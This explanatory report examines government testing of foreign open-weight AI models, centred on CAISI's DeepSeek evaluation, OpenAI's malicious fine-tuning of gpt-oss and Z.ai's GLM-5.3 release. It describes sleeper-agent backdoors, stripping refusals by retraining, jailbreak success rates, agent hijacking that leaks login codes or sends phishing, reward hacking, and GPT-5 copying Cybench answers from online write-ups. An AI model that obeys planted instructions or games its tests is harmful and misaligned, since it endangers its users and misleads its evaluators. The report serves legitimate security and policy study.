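# Government evaluation of foreign open-weight AI models as a substitute for developers' own safety testing

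## What are these evaluations, and why do governments run them?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Since 2025 governments have tested some of the most capable open-weight models after their release, especially those from Chinese companies. The most visible tester is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. CAISI's first published evaluation covered models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. NIST's announcement of 30 September 2025, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reported that three DeepSeek models lagged behind four American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

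Leading AI companies usually test their own models for dangers before and after release, and they can change or withhold a model that does badly. Some developers of open-weight models report little or no safety testing of their own. A government evaluation may then be the most thorough public check on such a model.

### Open weights and self-hosting

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn a prompt into an answer. A closed developer keeps the weights on its own servers and offers access through a chatbot app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send prompts and receive answers. An open-weight developer puts the weights on a public download site, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model on their own machines (self-hosting) and train it further.

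In December 2024 and January 2025, DeepSeek both published the weights of two models, V3 and R1, and launched a free chatbot app. In April 2025, Tim Fist (2025), who directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a nonpartisan US research organisation, told Congress that people had used the chatbot more than 800 million times in March and that downloads of DeepSeek's models had passed 12 million.

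The two routes differ greatly in privacy. Someone who types into the app sends the text to DeepSeek, and the House Select Committee on China accused the company of funnelling American users' data back to China, according to SiliconANGLE's *China's DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025). A bank that runs R1 on its own servers doesn't have to send DeepSeek anything. A customer can also pay another company to run the downloaded model, which is what CAISI wanted for its own tests. Hansen's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* described an official notice asking for vendors that could set up newly released open-weight models quickly, scale up on demand and keep no record of the data they processed.

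Self-hosting a model removes some protections. A provider that hosts a model can add system-level safeguards, such as filters, classifiers and monitoring, to catch dangerous requests or answers. The download includes only model-level safeguards, meaning refusal behaviour trained into the weights, and anyone who has the weights can try to train that behaviour away.

A downloaded model also keeps any unwelcome properties of its weights. A political slant that the developer trained into the model remains when it runs on an American server. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, would remain as well. Fist told Congress that there was no good way to detect backdoors. He cited work at the American developer Anthropic on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a preset condition is met, such as a certain date passing.

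Releasing weights is also, for practical purposes, permanent. A company that finds a fault in a hosted model can add a filter or take the model offline the same day. If the company has published the weights, it can delete its own download page and release a better version, but it cannot remove the copies other people have downloaded or make them install the replacement. An evaluation after release can therefore change what people know about a model and how they use it, but it cannot undo the release.

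Testing has been slow to adjust to this. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods mostly assume closed weights and miss risks specific to open ones. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family had been evaluated with all four of the approaches they propose, and most had been evaluated with none.

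### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in 2023 (House Science Committee hearing paper, 2026). The institute worked to understand and define the risks of AI systems and gave guidance on reducing them (Nextgov, *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, 2025). On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would be renamed CAISI and given new duties. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

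The department gave CAISI six tasks, four of which concern standards, American industry and government coordination. CAISI was to help write security guidelines and voluntary standards. It was to sign voluntary agreements with private developers, under which it would run unclassified tests for demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It was also to work with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies on evaluation methods, and to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

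The other two tasks covered foreign models. One was to assess the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. The other was to look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in the use of adversaries' systems, including backdoors and other covert behaviour. The word "safety" does not appear in any of the six tasks.

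Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece that the Harvard Kennedy School republished in part, saw a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

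For American models, MacKenzie's reading has proved fairly accurate. The institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that both continued on renegotiated terms. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations under such agreements, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently provided versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could assess the models' underlying capabilities. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains that an executive order of 2 June 2026 added another voluntary arrangement, under which the government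 may get access to a model for up to 30 days before release.

None of the developers in these announced agreements is Chinese. CAISI can start evaluating a model such as R1 from the published files, at the same time as everyone else. Carvao's description also fits this part of the work better, because the department described the tasks on foreign systems in terms of rivalry from the start.

The office has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By late October FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described the centre as "recently renamed". The tasks listed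 on its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, hardly differ from those of June 2025. Its assessments of DeepSeek and of a later Chinese model, GLM-5.2, carry the older name.

CAISI remains very small for these duties. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports an allocation of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it closer to one-sixth.

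### What the AI Action Plan told CAISI to do

Seven weeks after the renaming, on 23 July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, a long list of recommended actions for federal agencies. It is the document that NIST cites as the reason for the DeepSeek evaluation. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents, has the instructions on foreign models in separate places, under headings that have little to do with one another:

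- Under free speech and "American values", CAISI is to study frontier models from China (frontier models being the most capable of their time) for censorship and for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate".
- Under national security risks, CAISI and the security agencies are to assess vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence arising from adversaries' AI systems in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. These assessments should also cover the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of the competition.
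- In a passage on AI adoption, CAISI joins the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy and two White House offices in gathering and distributing intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, read the instruction on party talking points as "clearly focused on increasingly popular models from Chinese developers". In the same plan, the White House praised open-weight models for letting startups build without depending on a closed provider, and for serving businesses and governments whose data is too sensitive to send to one. It wanted the leading open models to be American, but left developers to choose between open and closed release.

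The plan does call for a search for dangerous capabilities, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. But CAISI was to conduct that search "in partnership with frontier AI developers". The White House's reason for looking there was that America leads in AI, so the risks in American frontier models are likely to preview what foreign adversaries will soon have.

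This makes sense for capabilities. DeepSeek is a follower developer, meaning that its best models trail the world's most capable by some months, so testing an American model this year gives some indication of what a Chinese model will be able to do next year. It gives much less indication of what safeguards the Chinese model will have. The American model's provider may use filters and monitoring to restrict access to its knowledge of pathogens, while an equally knowledgeable open-weight model may arrive later with neither. Testers have to examine the later model itself to learn how readily it refuses and how easily someone can strip the refusals out.

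### Three purposes

A government may evaluate a foreign open-weight model to learn how far a rival has come, to warn people who might use the model, or to find dangers that the developer should have looked for but did not. One test may serve more than one of these purposes, but they require different measurements, and the results are meant for different readers.

Fist made the case for measuring a rival's AI capabilities to a House science subcommittee on 8 April 2025, at a hearing titled "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". He said that DeepSeek's research was public and its reliance on American chips was known, yet its success caught Washington off guard, much as a Huawei phone with an unexpectedly advanced Chinese chip had done in 2023. As a result, he said, the first American reaction was "informed only by DeepSeek's analysis of its capabilities, rather than our independent analysis".

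Fist's own testimony illustrates the shortage. He estimated that DeepSeek's most impressive work was about eight months behind the state of the art by comparing V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a public leaderboard and a report of when Anthropic had finished training Sonnet. His only source for the $5.6 million cost of V3's computing was DeepSeek's technical report. Officials weighing export controls on chips would want firmer evidence.

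Fist proposed a permanent team of people who had worked on models of this size. The team would predict the capabilities of foreign models before their release, interpret foreign chip specifications, draw on the intelligence agencies and the leading American developers, and forecast the consequences for national security, particularly in cybersecurity and biology. He suggested placing the team at NIST, perhaps within the AI Safety Institute. Lutnick set similar tasks two months later.

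Governments also run these evaluations to warn anyone choosing a model. Fist thought the danger was modest as long as people used Chinese models only as chatbots. He worried more about agents, AI applications that pursue a goal on their own and may maintain a company's software or handle its accounts. If an organisation builds agents on a model that has a backdoor, or that obeys instructions an attacker has planted in an email, it brings that weakness into its own systems. Large organisations are also slow to change suppliers, so an early choice may last. NIST addressed its DeepSeek findings partly to these users, naming application developers and consumers among those at risk, and Lutnick concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

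In both of these jobs, the person running the model is a customer or an ally. When testers look for neglected dangers, they have to assume that this person means harm, and has downloaded the weights, trained away the refusals and wants help with a pathogen or a computer intrusion. A public warning does not deter such a person. Testers need to find out whether the model gives real help, which matters more than whether it ranks ahead of or behind an American one. The core purpose of in-house testing is to answer that question by testing the limits of a single model's capabilities, preferably before anyone can download it.

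Fist doubted that checks before release would be enough. He argued that if developers all over the world quickly publish models with the newest capabilities, dangerous ones will probably spread regardless of test results. He preferred "pre-deployment hardening", in which American companies that discover a new offensive capability in their own models tell the government and the operators of critical infrastructure, who then use the same models to find and repair weaknesses before others catch up. On this view, a test result is useful even when nobody can withhold the model, because defenders can act on the warning. The scheme depends on American models reaching each dangerous capability first, and it offers little protection against dangers found only in a foreign model.

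In their instructions to CAISI, the Commerce Department in June 2025 and the White House in July said they aimed to track a rival and protect American users from its products. Neither asked CAISI to make up for safety testing that foreign developers had left undone. Their wording leaves room for it, because the "capabilities" of an adversary's system could well include the ability to help build a weapon. But the mandate does not settle whether evaluations designed for the stated aims can also replace the developer's missing tests, or how much of that testing anyone could do from published weights.

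## What safety testing do the developers do themselves?

In-house testing, which a developer does on its own model with the power to change or withhold it, has six functions:

1. Measuring dangerous capabilities during training. Staff test unfinished versions of the model on biology or hacking, for example, and so learn early if a skill is growing faster than they had planned for.
2. Testing the worst case. Testers do what a capable attacker would do. They remove the model's refusals, give it tools, train it further on dangerous tasks and then measure how much help it can give.
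3. Testing for misaligned behaviour. Testers look for conduct that nobody asked for, such as deceiving the user, cheating on a task or behaving better when the model can tell that it is in a test.
4. Repairing what they find. Engineers retrain the model, filter its training data or add safeguards, and then test again.
5. Deciding whether to release. Someone with authority compares the results with a standard, ideally one written beforehand, and releases, delays or cancels the model.
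6. Monitoring and disclosing afterwards. The developer watches for misuse, reports incidents and publishes its results so that outsiders can check them.

Worst-case testing is more important when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. Publishing them also makes monitoring much weaker, because the developer can't see what people do with downloaded copies.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release

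OpenAI did worst-case testing on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. Developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated possible harms by reporting how often their models refused unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that such figures describe only the released version, which a determined attacker may alter.

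The OpenAI researchers therefore altered the model themselves, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They simulated an attacker with machine-learning expertise, data on harmful tasks and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build such a model from scratch but could do a good deal of further training on one. The researchers did that training with OpenAI's own most effective methods.

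The researchers first used reinforcement learning to stop the model from refusing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The researchers rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, while the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Refusal training like this model's gives little protection against anyone with the skill and equipment to retrain the model.

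Next they tried to make the model as good as possible at biology. They trained it to use a web browser while it worked. The training material included public and in-house biology questions, and laboratory protocols in which another OpenAI model, o3, had planted errors for it to find. They measured the result on four tests, and worked with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio on four more.

One of the tests asks about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. The published version of gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%. It was still much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data to address that weakness.

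OpenAI compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3 because it had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four in-house tests and lower on the other three. The two models scored about the same on SecureBio's tests.

Cybersecurity training achieved much less. The researchers used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. They reserved the professional-level challenges for the final test. Scores on that test rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints.

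The original model never refused these cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures were general errors, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public source code for flaws might manage that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

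According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also examined whether the release would advance the biology capabilities of open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

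That comparison covered three Chinese models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The researchers did not fine-tune these models or give them the same tools, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from them. If anything, this exaggerates how much gpt-oss added, which strengthens the conclusion that it added little.

Wallace and colleagues themselves point out a flaw in the argument from small additions. A series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, can bring open-weight models to a dangerous level without any one developer taking a big step. They also concede that a real attacker might get more out of the model, because the study used simple tools and limited training data, which had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The study did not look for deception or other misaligned behaviour. OpenAI set the threshold,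 ran most of the tests and made the decision, although it published enough for outsiders to argue with its reasoning.

### What the Chinese developers have published

Chinese developers have published less about their safety testing, though they may have done more than they have published. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is a Beijing company that researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019. It released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Each part of CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) lists Z.ai's reported results alongside CAISI's own findings. Z.ai had made claims about the model's coding ability, but CAISI recorded that it had reported no results on cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards.

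Two months later Z.ai published cyber scores for GLM-5.2 as a comparison in the model card for its successor, *GLM-5.3* (2026). The card gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks. CAISI had measured 21.4% with its own version of the test. Z.ai may have run these tests before it released GLM-5.2, or only when it needed a baseline for the next model. CAISI's entries are therefore good evidence of what Z.ai had not disclosed by July, but they only weakly indicate which tests it had not run.

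DeepSeek added a safety section to its paper on R1 when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version in September 2025, eight months after the weights came out. The company had run public and in-house safety benchmarks, tested the model in several languages and tried jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. It rated R1's own safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and as better when DeepSeek's risk-control system screened the conversation. That system is not part of the download. DeepSeek's researchers also warned that others could fine-tune away the model's protections. Their tests, however, dealt with what the released version would say, the approach the OpenAI team criticised.

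Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, included a short safety section in its 2025 technical report on Kimi K2. Moonshot used automated attacks to compare K2's answers to harmful requests with those of DeepSeek and Qwen models. Alibaba has released Qwen3Guard, a family of open-weight classifiers that a host can run alongside a model to screen prompts and answers. Both are useful, but neither measures how much a Kimi or Qwen model could help someone make a pathogen after they had removed its refusals.

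Some of these companies have promised to do more. Z.ai, under its old name, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories agree to set thresholds for severe risks and not to deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 Chinese companies that signed a domestic pledge in December 2024. The pledge includes red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

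The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gave DeepSeek and Z.ai an F in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. In the December edition, both rose to the D range, and Alibaba also scored there. No company in either edition did better than a C+. The graders relied on public documents and a questionnaire to the companies, so a company that tests its models without disclosing it will score much like one that does no testing.

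There are signs of such private work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai's engineers studied reward hacking in GLM-5.3 and tried to prevent it. Reward hacking is when a model tries to collect a training reward through a loophole without properly doing the task. The engineers also used a separate AI agent to grade the model's work, and accepted the agent's verdicts only if it passed a correct solution and failed an unfinished one. Reward hacking is a mild form of misaligned behaviour. Developers have commercial reasons to look for it, since a model that games its training learns less, but those reasons do not extend to checking whether the model would deceive its users.

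### Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company needed time to test and strengthen the safety controls. Meanwhile, it would give selected security partners access in controlled environments.

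GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. Z.ai had deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws in software. It had not set out to make the model so much better at turning those flaws into attacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The *GLM-5.3* model card describes this as a cyber capability that "developed faster than we expected". Evidently somebody at Z.ai was measuring it, and the company published the results:

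| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find and confirm flaws in source code (1,507 tasks) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | Build an attack from a known flaw in a browser's code engine (41 tasks) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym | Build attacks against the clock (869 tasks; number completed in 2 hours / 6 hours) | 29 / 39 | 105 / 130 | 181 / 247 | 216 / 293 |

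GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws, but clearly worse at exploiting them. In the model card, Z.ai explains the set-up in some detail, including the steps it took to stop the model from looking up answers online. But these were the company's own figures, and Baptista and Chen noted in their news report on the launch that nobody had independently verified them.

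Z.ai had also tested the model on real software, working with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with Chinese security firms such as Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). These tests found 2,436 confirmed vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Reports differ on their severity. ChinaTechNews reported that more than 1,000 were rated medium to high, while Axios reported that Z.ai's GLM models had found more than 1,000 critical or high-severity vulnerabilities.

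The company announced these finds along with the model, so the work behind them came before the two-week delay. Finding thousands of flaws shows that the model is powerful and useful to defenders, who can repair what it finds. But it doesn't show whether the model would refuse to help a criminal, or how long it would keep refusing if the criminal persisted, which is the question the delay raised.

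The delay applied only to the weights. Paying customers could already use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's subscriptions and API. Z.ai could block the accounts of customers who misused it, but acknowledged that it would have no such control once the weights were public.

All the accounts describe the delay as Z.ai's own decision, and there is no sign that a regulator ordered it, although analysts had told Shen (2026) of the *South China Morning Post* in July that Beijing might come to see such models as too dangerous for open release. Z.ai chose the partners and set the length of the delay before the testing was complete. OpenAI had at least named the capability level that its advisers would check gpt-oss against. Z.ai's model card contains no comparable threshold, so outsiders cannot tell what result, if any, would have led the company to wait longer or withhold the weights permanently.

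There was some doubt that the weights would appear. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) recorded that on 18 August they were on neither Hugging Face nor ModelScope, two large download sites for models. Z.ai put them on Hugging Face on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. By early September the site showed about 410,000 downloads over the previous month and 37 compressed versions made by others. The smallest that KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) listed takes up 217 gigabytes, too much for an ordinary computer, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could run it.

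The GLM-5.3 licence has an unusual safety condition. Any business that sells access to hosted models, and whose group has revenue above $10 billion over twelve months, must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it. The condition might lead the largest cloud companies to add their own filters, but it doesn't apply to smaller hosts or people who run the model privately. A day earlier, Z.ai released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under a standard licence without this condition.

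After the release, Z.ai's model card still contained only capability scores. It had no refusal rates, no results for jailbreaks or agent hijacking (planting instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so that it does an attacker's task), and no comparison of the model before and after the extra work. Z.ai said it had tested and strengthened the model, and there is no particular reason to disbelieve it, but KIberblick concluded that outsiders could not judge what Z.ai had achieved in the two weeks.

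Outsiders soon tested GLM-5.3 themselves. CAISI published an assessment of its cyber capabilities on 17 September. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They found that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse", but accepted that defenders could benefit from it too.

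Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Claude also had the advantage of filters on Anthropic's servers. Still, a bypass rate of 64% at best is poor for a model that its developer had held back to strengthen. The figures don't show whether the delay helped, because the safeguards may have been weaker before it. Finding out would require running the same attacks on the 14 August version of the model and on the weights Z.ai released on 28 August, and probably only Z.ai still has both.

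## What did the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation measure and find?

CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation on 30 September 2025, the same month that DeepSeek's own safety results for R1 appeared. CAISI's evaluation was the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models. R1 dates from January 2025, and R1-0528 is a revised version from 28 May. V3.1 came out in August and performed best of the three. CAISI compared them with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini, the open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

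The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set scoring method. Thirteen measured performance, and the other six apparently covered security and political content. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with academic institutions and other federal agencies. Private benchmarks are harder to game because developers don't have the questions to train their models on.

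Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using the developers' APIs. That can apply only to DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, since OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of the other three private. Running DeepSeek's weights itself let CAISI keep the test questions from DeepSeek and test the model that anyone can download, without any filters that DeepSeek puts around its own app.

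NIST's announcement mostly gave ratios, such as "12 times more likely", and gave absolute rates for both sides only in its jailbreaking comparison. Ticong reported several other absolute rates from the full evaluation. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* adds one more, but it is a less careful account that describes all 19 benchmarks as capability tests.

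| Test | DeepSeek model | Rate | US comparison | Rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: hacking tasks solved | V3.1 | 40% | GPT-5 | 74% | Ticong |
| SWE-bench Verified: software faults fixed | V3.1 | 55% | GPT-5 and similar | 63–67% | Ticong |
| Hijacked agent tries to send out a login code | R1 | 37% | US models | 4% | Ticong |
| Hijacked agent writes phishing emails | V3.1 | 48% | Leading US model | 0% | Daily Security Review |
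| Jailbroken model responds to a malicious request | R1-0528 | 94% | US reference models | 8% | NIST |
| Agreement with party narratives, in English | V3.1 | 5% | US reference models | 2–3% | Ticong |
| Agreement with party narratives, in Chinese | V3.1 | 12% | US reference models | 2–3% | Ticong |

### Capability

The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where NIST reported that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks".

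"20% more" can mean 20 percentage points higher or a fifth larger. The absolute rates suggest the second meaning. On SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix real past faults in open-source software, DeepSeek scored 55% and the American models scored up to 67%, which is 12 points higher but 22% more. On Cybench, a hacking test, the scores were 40% and 74%, a gap of 34 points, or 85% more. "Over 20%" therefore covers both a modest lead in repairing software and a very large one in hacking. Daily Security Review gives the range as 20% to 80% more, which fits this reading fairly well.

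Cybench has only 40 tasks, of which V3.1 solved about 16 and GPT-5 about 30. Each task is worth 2.5 points, so a few lucky or improper solutions can noticeably change a score. In a separate review, published by NIST, CAISI checked transcripts from its own tests for improper solutions. It found three instances in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench task by finding the answer online. In one, the model fetched a published write-up of the challenge and submitted the hidden text from it. CAISI found none for R1 or R1-0528, and its list of reviewed models does not include V3.1.

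Even if GPT-5 lost three whole tasks for this, its score would fall only to about 66%, still far above V3.1's 40%. CAISI ran some models through the tasks several times, so the real effect was probably smaller. The review also gives looking up code on SWE-bench Verified as an example. The gap on that benchmark was narrower, so a few looked-up answers would matter more.

V3.1 did much better on questions that call for a single answer than on long tasks. iHLS, an Israeli security news site, reported that the DeepSeek and American models performed almost equally well on science and general knowledge, with a slight American lead in mathematics. Ticong reported that V3.1's accuracy was uneven on complex, multi-step tasks and that its code was more often incomplete or faulty.

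Scores on long tasks also depend on how the tester sets up the agent, including which tools it gets and how much text it may read and write. CAISI sets the text limit in "weighted tokens" (tokens are the word fragments a model processes). It defined the unit in an appendix to the DeepSeek evaluation and still used it in 2026, when it allowed another DeepSeek model 500,000 weighted tokens on SWE-bench Verified, according to NIST.

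Developers make these choices differently, and often to their own advantage. Daily Security Review reported that CAISI's scores differed from the developers' own, particularly in software engineering, where the developers had been optimistic. CAISI attributed the differences to agent set-ups, token budgets, available tools, chance and variations in the data. This is a good reason to have one tester run every model, and to trust the gap between two of CAISI's scores more than either score alone, since a larger token budget might have raised both.

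### Cost

NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to perform at a similar level across all 13 performance benchmarks. Axios identified the American model as GPT-5-mini.

CAISI compared the total cost of completing the tasks. DeepSeek was known for being cheap and had low list prices, but those prices are per token, and users pay for every token a model uses, including wasted ones. A model with half the price per token costs 50% more to use if it needs three times as many tokens. Ticong reported that GPT-5-mini was cheaper than DeepSeek once the testers had counted retries, calls to outside tools and completion of the work.

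If a job costs a dollar with V3.1 and 65 cents with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-mini costs 35% less, but V3.1 costs about 54% more. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, wrongly reported that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more than the American one.

CAISI matched GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V3.1 by performance rather than size, as iHLS noted. That is the sensible comparison for a buyer, who wants a certain quality of work and doesn't care how large a model produces it. NIST's heading refers to DeepSeek models costing more than "comparable U.S. models", but the 35% figure covers only GPT-5-mini. It does not show that GPT-5 or Opus 4 was also cheaper than V3.1. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI explained how it had chosen the pair and acknowledged limits in comparing their costs directly.

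CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself to test them, but it calculated costs from API prices, according to Crypto News Navigator's *The US government labels DeepSeek a national security risk*. The comparison left out self-hosting, where a company pays for chips and electricity instead of tokens. This is an option with DeepSeek but not with GPT-5-mini. A company that already owns suitable machines might reach a different answer on cost, and open weights appeal most to such companies.

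Ticong also reported that V3.1 took an average of 1.7 seconds to respond, compared with 1.2 seconds for the leading American models, and could handle only 64,000 tokens at once, which slowed longer jobs. Daily Security Review described both as shortcomings of the deployments CAISI tested. Another host might do better, since speed depends on the host as well as the model.

The cost finding was soon out of date because prices change quickly. Crypto News Navigator pointed out that the comparison omitted newer and cheaper DeepSeek models. By 2026, CAISI itself found DeepSeek's V4 more cost-efficient than a small American rival on five of seven benchmarks, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

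### Agent hijacking

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to sort their email, and one message contains an instruction to forward a login code to a stranger. If the agent sends the code instead of just sorting the email, it has been hijacked. According to NIST, such attacks typically aim to steal the user's data or run malicious software.

CAISI gave agents tasks in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions to draw them away from the user's job. Agents built on R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on the American frontier models in the evaluation. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, or sent out users' login credentials.

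The "12 times" figure does not show how often an agent fails, because failure rates of 12% and 1% give the same ratio as 60% and 5%. The results for one of the individual attacks are more informative. R1 tried to send out two-factor codes, the temporary codes that back up a password, in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models, a ratio of about nine.

Even the low American rate leaves some risk. If an attack that succeeds 4% of the time is tried five times, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. For R1, the chance is about 90%. A business that let an agent built on an American model read mail from strangers would still want other protections, and a business using R1 could expect to lose a code within a few attempts.

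NIST's headline 12-fold ratio is for R1-0528 because it was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. It wasn't the most capable, and a customer would be more likely to choose V3.1. Daily Security Review reported that in one set of tests, V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading American model in none, so no ratio can be calculated. V3.1, DeepSeek's newest model, appears to be no safer in this respect than the older ones, and someone who read only the headline would probably underestimate the risk of using it. MeriTalk incorrectly attributed the 12-fold figure to DeepSeek's "most current" model.

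All of these rates depend on which attacks CAISI used, a point CAISI had made itself in earlier work on hijacking tests. In that work, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested attacks far better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose dramatically when testers wrote new attacks specifically for the upgraded model, according to NIST. A real attacker can also study a particular model for weak points. In its DeepSeek announcement, NIST did not say whether CAISI had tailored attacks to each model. If CAISI used the same attacks on all of them, the American models' 4% could greatly underestimate what a determined attacker would achieve. DeepSeek's figures could also rise, but they have less room to do so.

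### Jailbreaking

CAISI also sent the models overtly malicious requests, combined with a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, and the American reference models to 8%. The ratio is about 12, as it was for hijacking, but the absolute rates are more alarming because R1-0528's refusal training gave almost no protection against this attack.

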